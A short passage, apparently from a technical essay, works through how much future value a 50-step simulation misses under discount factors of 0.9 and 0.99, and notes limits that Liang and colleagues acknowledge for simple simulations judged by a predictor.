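With *γ* = 0.9, a perfectly accurate simulation of the next 50 steps could miss about 0.05 out of a possible total value of 10. If people care more about the distant future and *γ* is 0.99, it could miss about 60 out of 100, which is most of what matters. Liang and colleagues also acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture complicated processes with many stages. A longer simulation would cover more of the future, but it would have to predict events that the judge also finds hard to predict.
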